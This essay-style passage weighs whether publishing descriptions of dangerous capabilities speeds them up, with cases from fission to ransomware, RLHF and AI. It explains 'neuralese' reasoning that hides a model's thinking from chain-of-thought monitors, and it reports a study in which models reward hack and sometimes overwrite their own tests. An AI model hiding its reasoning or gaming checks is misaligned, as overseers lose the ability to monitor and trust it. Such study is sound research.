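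The paper also fell far short of explaining how to build a bomb. The physicists who wrote it had tons of natural uranium in mind, and expected nuclear power to come well before a weapon. A year later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, did the calculation that led to the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody published that calculation at the time. Germany never built a bomb, although its programme began at about the same time as Britain's.

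Withholding results worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded others to do the same. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon was suitable for slowing the neutrons in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the measurement, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to keep it secret. German physicists later wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

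Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is uncertain, because Germany would still have faced years of work after building a reactor, but publication would probably have put its programme on a better route. The silence also misled Britain. French physicists who had settled on heavy water escaped there after France fell, and the British followed their lead.

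A more formal system began in June 1940, after physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection to fission. Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send papers related to fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, without any government involvement. Breit offered authors eventual publication with the original date, so they wouldn't lose credit for being first. The editor of *Physical Review* sent withheld papers for publication in March 1946 (APS News, 2024).

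In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the military, looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb too. The missing articles suggested that people who knew more than he did thought a bomb was worth the effort, though they didn't show that one was possible.

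Flerov's inference probably didn't cause the Soviet programme. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already proposed military work on atomic energy, citing recent papers mostly published abroad. The Soviet programme stalled after the German invasion in June 1941. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flerov argued at a seminar in Kazan for resuming it, so he may have needed little persuading when he noticed the gaps in the journals. The government also had better evidence than those gaps. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that secret reports on British and American efforts led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. The silence in the journals probably strengthened a case that Flerov and the spies were making anyway.

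### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first known case was a crime, not a publication. In 1989, a program called the AIDS Information Trojan scrambled the names of files on victims' computers and demanded money to restore them. The scheme failed technically because the key to undo the damage could be recovered from the program itself. Police arrested its creator, Joseph Popp, and prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of blackmail, but he was mentally unfit to stand trial.

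Adam Young and Moti Yung, computer scientists at Columbia, worked out how an attacker could avoid that weakness. *Cryptovirology* (1996), which they presented at a leading security conference, described the design and the idea of collecting the ransom in electronic money. In a 2017 article, also called *Cryptovirology*, they say this is exactly the business model of modern ransomware, by then an estimated $1 billion-a-year industry.

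Young and Yung meant to warn people, and recommended backups and other defences. Most of the reactions they describe were sceptical. Some thought the attack offered nothing beyond deleting a victim's files, and others said nobody would ever pay. An expert on computer viruses dismissed their 2004 book on the subject as of little practical use. Young and Yung complain that security companies were reluctant to describe the attack in detail or discuss defences. Defenders therefore made little use of what could have been a very long head start.

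Most criminals seem to have made little use of it either. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", a simpler kind of ransomware that locked the victim's screen without encrypting files. Criminals still preferred this cruder method more than a decade after the 1996 design, which suggests that the design wasn't the main thing they had lacked.

They also needed a safe way to get paid. According to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*, large-scale ransomware had to wait for a communication channel that police would struggle to monitor and a way to pay outside the regulated financial system. The Tor network provided the channel from 2004, and criminals began using Bitcoin for ransoms on a large scale in about 2013.

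In the simple model of acceleration, the input date for mass ransomware is therefore about 2013. The 1996 paper could have brought mass ransomware forward only if nobody else would have thought of the same design by then. That seems unlikely, because Popp had already tried the crime and the technique that fixed its weakness was standard textbook cryptography. Individual criminals may have learned from the paper, but the evidence shows only that it came before mass ransomware, and suggests that it sped up the development of mass ransomware very little, if at all.

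News of successful attacks probably had a larger effect. In 2016 a Hollywood hospital paid a $17,000 ransom in bitcoin, and the press covered it widely. Young and Yung describe a spiral in which attacks led to more coverage and the coverage drew in more criminals. Each report showed readers that victims would pay, which the sceptics had doubted. This fits the evidence from AI laboratories that a demonstration is more persuasive than a design.

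### Al-Qaeda's interest in biological and chemical weapons

On 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, sent a message to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. He wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The message was among the files on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said the computers had come from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length.

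Al-Zawahiri didn't say which warnings he meant. He may have meant a television appearance in November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger of anthrax. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of Cohen with the bag. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, says instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

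Al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction in general predated the message. Harmouch (2026) describes it as a longstanding ambition, and in 1998 bin Laden had called getting such weapons a religious duty. The organisation also had a committee for them within a structure it set up in the early 1990s. According to the Long War Journal (2005), a man known as Abu Khabab was working independently before April 1999, either for himself or for an Egyptian group. It also reports that al-Zawahiri complained that al-Qaeda had been slow to recognise the value of chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to nuclear ones.

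The warnings therefore seem to have redirected a group that already wanted terrible weapons towards a particular kind. Al-Zawahiri's account is unusually direct evidence of this, but he was also trying to persuade Atif to support a project, and may have mentioned the enemy's fear because it made the weapons sound effective.

The warnings al-Zawahiri described contained a goal and a claim that it was easy to reach, so they were at most level two on the scale of concreteness. He looked for more detail in books and scientific journals, but told Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward. He seems to have recognised, like the laser builders Harry Collins studied, that reading wouldn't be enough.

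The project began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to get the materials he needed and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree in science. The invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in late 2001. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, al-Zawahiri later cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway for "something better", which suggests that the leadership didn't think crude poisons were worth using.

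If the officials did say in their warnings that such weapons were easy to make, they were wrong, at least in al-Qaeda's case. An exaggerated warning is too inaccurate to count as an information hazard, but it may have attracted al-Zawahiri more than an accurate one would have. A warning that stressed how often well-funded groups fail might have put him off. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had far more money than al-Qaeda's project and was legally protected from state interference, but its attempt to use anthrax in 1993 still failed.

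### Software flaws

Security researchers publish tens of thousands of software flaws every year. Publication lets companies fix the flaws, but it also shows attackers where to look. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used records from 11 million computers running Symantec antivirus software to compare attacks before and after disclosure. When they found a file that exploited a known flaw, they looked up when it had first appeared on any of those computers.

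The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited between 2008 and 2011, before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

Disclosure probably led many more people to exploit these flaws, though it couldn't have caused the first attacks, which had already happened.

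The size of the increase is less certain. Bilge and Dumitras counted distinct malicious files, some of which were repackaged copies of the same attack, though they doubt that repackaging explains so large an increase. More files also don't necessarily mean more victims, since disclosure lets people install a fix. And they worked backwards from files that Symantec had learned to recognise, so they could have missed earlier attacks that looked different.

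Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* comes closer to measuring how much publication itself speeds up attacks. It reports that when someone released working attack code before a fix was available, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average. Flaws with public attack code also had about 15 times as much attack activity as flaws without it. Some of this difference may exist because researchers chose to write code for the flaws that attackers would have wanted most anyway. Even so, a speedup of about three months is plausible for a description at level four.

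Since then, AI has greatly increased the number of published flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026.

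Even if the share of published flaws that are exploited stays the same, the number exploited doubles when the number published doubles. The table combines these figures with two other VulnCheck counts. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, and Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 in the first half of 2026. The last row is approximate because it comes from subtracting the first-half figures from the November totals.

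| Period | Published flaws | Newly exploited flaws | Ratio | Newly exploited per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% | 74 |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% | 83 |
| July to 13 November 2026 | about 65,000 | about 870 | 1.3% | about 190 |

The ratio was steady within 2026 but lower than the 1.8% of 2025. If it had stayed at 1.8%, attackers would have exploited about 1,840 flaws by mid-November instead of 1,363. Still, 1,363 is 54% more than in all of 2025, with seven weeks of the year left.

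Other counts differ widely. Hinton (2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*) reports that Cisco's security unit found a 105% rise in published flaws over a year, but only a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. Woollacott (2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*) reports that Google found exploitation had risen by almost 100%. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the published count even if attacks don't change.

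The ratio also isn't the chance that disclosing a flaw leads to an attack. Many newly exploited flaws are from earlier years, and Garrity found that 23% of the flaws on the first-half list had been exploited by the day they were published. A better test is how many flaws attackers exploit soon after publication. About 200 reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days in the first half of 2026, nearly the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number published was 45% higher than in the previous six months. This suggests attackers were short of something other than descriptions, such as time or worthwhile targets. That may have changed after June, when the monthly number of newly exploited flaws more than doubled.

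### Descriptions that led to nothing

Fission, ransomware and al-Qaeda's message are well known because they had consequences, or nearly did, so such cases are a poor guide to how often descriptions have any effect. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 designs for dangerous technologies and people later build 10 of them. If historians write about 8 of those 10, and about only 2 of the 990 that nobody built, then 80% of the well-known designs will have been built, compared with 1% of all the designs published.

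Some published designs were never built. In 1929 the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth described a giant mirror in orbit that could concentrate sunlight on a point on the Earth. German researchers studied it as a weapon during the Second World War, but they had no way of getting it into space. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and warned that they might destroy life on Earth. The book attracted a great deal of attention, but nobody has built such machines. Both ideas are still famous, so they are probably not typical of published designs that nobody built.

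In other work, Young and Yung say that researchers have fully described many other attacks of the same general kind, and that most people have overlooked them. Most of these attacks are meant to steal information without anyone noticing, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that nobody has used them.

Software flaws are the closest thing to a fair sample, because they go into public databases whether or not anyone exploits them. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Attackers also didn't exploit most of the flaws that had public attack code. According to CIO Dive, researchers found such code for about 10,500 flaws in 2025. VulnCheck's list of newly exploited flaws had 884 entries that year, so even if all of them had public code, they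 would be only about 8% of those 10,500. Much of the AI-generated code didn't work, which may also be true of many speculative designs.

These percentages don't transfer directly to dangerous AI capabilities. An attacker who ignores one flaw can choose from thousands of others, many of which do much the same thing. A design for a new capability may have few substitutes, so a reader who could build it might be more likely to try.

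A fair study of such designs would have to choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later. For example, it could include every paper that described a new kind of attack at the main security conferences between 1990 and 2005. People who didn't know the outcomes would rate how concrete and promising each design was. Others would then find out when the necessary inputs became available, whether anyone built the design within 20 years, and whether the builders had read the paper. To estimate how much publication sped up development, the study would also need similar designs that were kept secret, such as inventions under secrecy orders.

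Even a study like this would miss readers who left no trace. We know about al-Zawahiri's message only because a journalist happened to buy the computer that contained it. The sample would also have to be large. If people build about 1% of published designs, 300 papers would include only about three cases, far too few to estimate how often publication was the cause.

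## What happened after AI capabilities were described in public?

Papers, release dates and founders' statements provide a fairly good public record of AI development. For each case, we can ask what was public, who acted on it, what they say influenced them, and what they were already doing.

### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell along a smooth curve as they added training text, compute or parameters (the model's weights). With enough text and compute, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. A company could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

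Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI was acting on its own research and could have done so without publishing it, so any speedup from publication has to come from other companies.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
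| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |

Other companies were already building larger models. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG less than three weeks after "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" appeared, so it must have done most of the work earlier. The general finding wasn't new either, since Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar curves for language, images and speech in 2017 without setting off a race to build larger models.

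Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the 2020 paper had led the field to train larger and larger models. But GPT-3 came out so soon after the 2020 paper that we can't use the dates to separate their effects. If a demonstration persuades people more than a design does, GPT-3 probably had the larger effect.

Some of the paper's advice was also wrong. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and did better on most tests. So publishing the scaling laws may have led rivals to spend money on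 large models some months sooner, but it also led them to spend some of it inefficiently.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and another learned to move the robot in ways the first predicted the person would prefer. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

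OpenAI later used RLHF to train language models to give answers that people prefer. It was part of the training of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, more than five years after the paper. Christiano recalls that a prototype using the language models of 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. In the simple model of acceleration, a good enough language model was the missing input.

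The companies that used RLHF early had close ties to the paper. DeepMind co-wrote it and announced a chatbot trained this way two months before ChatGPT. Anthropic, which was also using the method by then, was founded by former OpenAI staff, including two of the paper's authors. Meta, which had no part in the paper, released an RLHF-trained chat model in July 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how popular such a product could be. This suggests that the method spread first through people who already knew it, and then because of ChatGPT's success.

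In an essay in early 2023, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

His critics thought the effect was much larger. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He also argued that other laboratories were not about to do the same, since the only other one focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI employees.

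Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a much better model than the public had seen. He thought training it to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 anyway. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, apparently without RLHF, as evidence that imitation wasn't good enough. But another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly.

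Habryka and Christiano ended up closer to agreement on how much ChatGPT had increased AI investment. Habryka estimated total investment at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was then willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%.

| Who | What they imagined removing | Delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | a few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
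| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought the new money went more directly towards advanced AI than most investment did. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. These numbers are all guesses by people with a stake in the argument, and they concern a whole research programme and a product. The effect of publishing the 2017 paper must be smaller, since OpenAI would still have had the method if it had kept the paper secret.

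Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. That seems right, but if RLHF would otherwise have arrived two years later, both the benefit to safety research and the harm from faster progress come from having it two years sooner.

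### Warnings that attracted builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, since the early 2000s. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman posted that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can.) Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when few took the subject seriously, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

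Altman helped found OpenAI, so he is a good witness to that decision. But he wrote the post more than seven years later, and he may have written it partly to annoy its subject, a fierce public critic of the company.

Other accounts support the part about DeepMind's funding. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Thiel, an early investor, and inspired one of its founders. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also says that he helped introduce the founders to their first funder. However, Yudkowsky could have made the introduction without publishing anything, though his writing was presumably part of why Thiel knew him.

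DeepMind's founders were also already interested in AGI. One of them, Shane Legg, had worked at a startup with similar aims around 2000 and wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Hagey recounts that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and only later came to fear it. Some of his early influence therefore came from promoting the technology rather than warning about it.

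In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). That May he told Elon Musk, who became a co-founder, in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public years later through a lawsuit, shows that Altman took the danger seriously and was also worried about a particular rival. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hagey describes conversations between Altman and Thiel about DeepMind's progress.

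There is good evidence that warnings influenced the people who started OpenAI, but it is much harder to say how much sooner AI advanced as a result. Some of OpenAI's first researchers would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, for example, left Google to join. But OpenAI made much larger language models than its rivals in 2020. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited another year or two to build models that large, and there would have been no ChatGPT to start a race in 2022.

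These warnings contained a goal and reasons to think it was achievable, but no method. If they sped up AI, they did so by attracting money and talented people, which the simple model leaves out. Removing all the technical detail from a warning may therefore not remove its main effect. Al-Zawahiri similarly read that a weapon was dangerous and went looking for a specialist, but the founders of AI companies were far more capable of building what they read about.

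### *AI 2027* and reasoning without words

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies build superhuman systems within a few years. They describe a technique they call "neuralese recurrence", which the fictional leading company adopts in March 2027.

Most reasoning models work through a problem by writing text, called a chain of thought, and reading it back. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, each choice carries about 16.6 bits of information. Inside the model, however, each step produces a list of several thousand numbers. A list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. With neuralese, the model passes this list back to its early layers, so it can continue reasoning without writing anything. People could then no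 longer check the model for bad intentions by reading its chain of thought.

The scenario credits this idea to Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, who described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Starting with GPT-2, they gradually replaced the written steps in its training examples with internal lists of numbers. On a set of logic puzzles that required searching through many connections, the resulting model did better than one that reasoned in text. They published their code as well as the method, so their work was at level four on the scale of concreteness four months before *AI 2027* came out.

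They weren't the first to work on related ideas either. They cite research from 2023 on looped transformers, which run the same layers of a network several times before producing a token. In February 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a larger model of this type, using a "recurrent depth approach". The word "neuralese" is also older. Langtree (2026), in *Neuralese Recurrence*, explains that it first described messages that cooperating AI agents had invented to talk to each other.

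The scenario brought the technique to a very large new audience. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, says about a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in an interview, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that he had read it. The scenario also gave companies a reason not to use the technique. In one ending, companies see the danger and keep their models reasoning in English, and humanity survives. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he hoped researchers considering neuralese would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story.

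On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new Astra model. The claim came from an anonymous source, according to Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki didn't deny the report, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Three months later, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

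Even if the report is right, looping differs somewhat from what the scenario described. A looped model does more computation before each token, while neuralese replaces tokens with internal numbers. Both let a model do more reasoning that nobody can read, which is why safety researchers, including Kokotajlo, were alarmed.

A similar technique from OpenAI was reported 17 months after the *AI 2027* scenario, but the scenario was not necessarily its source. The reported technique is closer to one that Geiping and colleagues had already published under nearly the same name. Researchers also trace the ideas to earlier papers. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Hao and colleagues with showing that a model can keep several lines of reasoning open at once in this way, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites Geiping's paper. No developer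 seems to have credited *AI 2027*.

The scenario also gives a reason why companies hadn't adopted neuralese by 2025. During most of training, an ordinary model can learn from every word of a sentence at once, because it already has the text. With neuralese, each step depends on the internal result of the previous one, so the model has to process the words in order, which makes poor use of expensive chips. A company needs a way around that inefficiency, and the scenario didn't provide one. In the simple model, publishing it therefore saved developers no time. It might still have drawn somebody's attention to the papers, or discouraged a company from using them, but there is no evidence of either.

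### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

In 2021 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, were preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. As an exercise, they tested whether their software could propose toxic molecules instead of useful ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reports that within hours the software had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

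Urbina and colleagues didn't make any of the molecules, and they published neither the list nor the modified model. Readers learned that AI could design such molecules and roughly what kind of software had done it, which puts the report between levels two and three. Anyone with similar tools and bad intentions could probably have thought of the idea. Fabio Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the work was no different from what the company normally did.

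The visible response came from people who wanted to prevent misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the report as a wake-up call for companies in the field. The US National Academies host slides on the report by the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins. He and his co-author Filippa Lentzos also discussed what scientists could learn from the case on a Lawfare podcast (2022).

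No attack is publicly known to have used the report, though a secret project might have left no trace. A prediction may be wrong, and an attacker with a list of predicted molecules would still need to make one and spread it. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat of AI-designed agents unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. A new agent might bring little benefit to an attacker who could already make a known one, unless it was easier to produce or harder to detect. So the report probably sped up the development of chemical weapons very little, although some people may have learned from it about a use of AI that they hadn't considered.

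### Descriptions that become training data

Companies train language models on public text, including text about how AI systems might misbehave. Describing a dangerous behaviour could therefore make later models more likely to behave that way. This harm would come from changing how models behave, not from speeding up their development.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model can pick up reward hacking from documents that discuss it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing what the person wanted. They used a language model to write two sets of documents, one of about 150 million tokens saying that Anthropic's model Claude always cheats in this way when it can, and one of about 92 million saying that it never does. Neither set contained examples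 of a model actually cheating.

They then continued training several models on one set or the other and tested them on tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing product review from a mixed set of facts. The table shows results for the two most capable models, one called XL and one from the company's small Haiku series.

| Share of responses with | Model | No extra documents | "Claude cheats" | "Claude never cheats" |
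|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Training on documents that only claimed that Claude cheats nearly doubled the rate of cheating in both models. One of the other models didn't cheat more after training on these documents, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The more serious kind of cheating stayed rare. After a little further training that taught Haiku only how to format its answers, the version trained on the "Claude cheats" documents tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version without extra documents.

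Before releasing a model, companies normally train it further to be helpful and harmless. Similar training by Hu and colleagues removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, though some milder effects remained. But the documents may still influence a model that behaves well after this training. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that looked normal after further training and rewarded them for cheating. The models that had read the "Claude cheats" documents began reasoning about reward much more often than the others.

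The amount of text was also unrealistically large. Most of the change had happened by the time the models had trained on about 59 million tokens, or roughly 44 million words, the equivalent of 440 long books. Some change was visible at the first check, after about 14 million tokens, or around 2,000 essays of 5,000 words each. The models also trained on all of it together at the end of their initial training, which probably gave it more influence than if it had been mixed into trillions of other tokens. A single post about a new danger is therefore unlikely to have much effect by itself, but a large public discussion might.

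Two later studies come closer to realistic conditions. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat during training and then began to misbehave in other ways. According to a passage quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), published papers on AI misbehaviour seemed to influence the models in some of the tests. That would be an effect of real publications, but it was observed without a controlled comparison.

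In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Models chose harmful actions more often when the text included more documents about badly behaved AI, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced that rate from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. A company worried about public warnings could therefore add documents about well-behaved AI to its training data, or filter the warnings out, and people could keep publishing them.

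Training data can also affect capabilities if it explains how to build something. One example is the paper whose method GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt from memory in Epoch AI's test. The documents Hu and colleagues used contained no such instructions, and training on them made the models slightly less capable.

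## When is it better to withhold a description?

Withholding a design can be worse than publishing it, even if publication would speed up the development of a dangerous capability. Withholding keeps the design from people who would work on defences and from critics who could show the author that it doesn't work. The better choice depends on what kind of information the author has, who else has it, and what defenders could do with it.

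### What kind of information is it?

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In AI, an example would be the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computers. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. An example would be the suggestion that a model could reason in lists of numbers instead of words, if it reached a developer who hadn't thought of it.

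An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. Suppose a report tests fifty published ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training and names the most effective one. An attacker who reads it can skip the other forty-nine. A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. Some subjects attract cranks, and serious academics avoid them to protect their reputations. If publishing descriptions of speculative AI disasters made a researcher look like a crank, able colleagues might also avoid working on defences against those disasters.

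Leaving the details out of a paper removes a data hazard but not an idea hazard. A conspicuous gap may also attract attention, as when Georgy Flerov noticed that nuclear papers had vanished from the journals. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An author who announces that a design is too dangerous to publish tells rivals that somebody believes in it, so it is safer to withhold the design without saying so.

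Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of publishing. An author can use his types to notice a risk, but they aren't enough to decide what to do about it.

### When several people have the same design

Suppose several people have each worked out the same dangerous design, and each decides alone whether to publish. They all want what is best for the world, but they judge the risks differently. The design becomes public if even one of them publishes, so the most optimistic person effectively decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

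One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep that secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

In the mathematical version, each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so publishing does harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens about 16% of the time. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.841^N.

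| People who have the design | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

A majority vote would do much better. With five voters, at least three would have to make the same mistake for the vote to go wrong, and the chance of that is about 3%. Consulting even two trusted colleagues helps a lot, since a majority of the three would be wrong about 7% of the time.

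People who can't consult each other can still allow for the curse by publishing only when their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off for four people is an estimate of about 1. If all four used it, the chance of publishing the harmful design above would fall from 50% to 9%. This caution has a fairly small downside, since a design whose publication was worth +1 would still come out 94% of the time.

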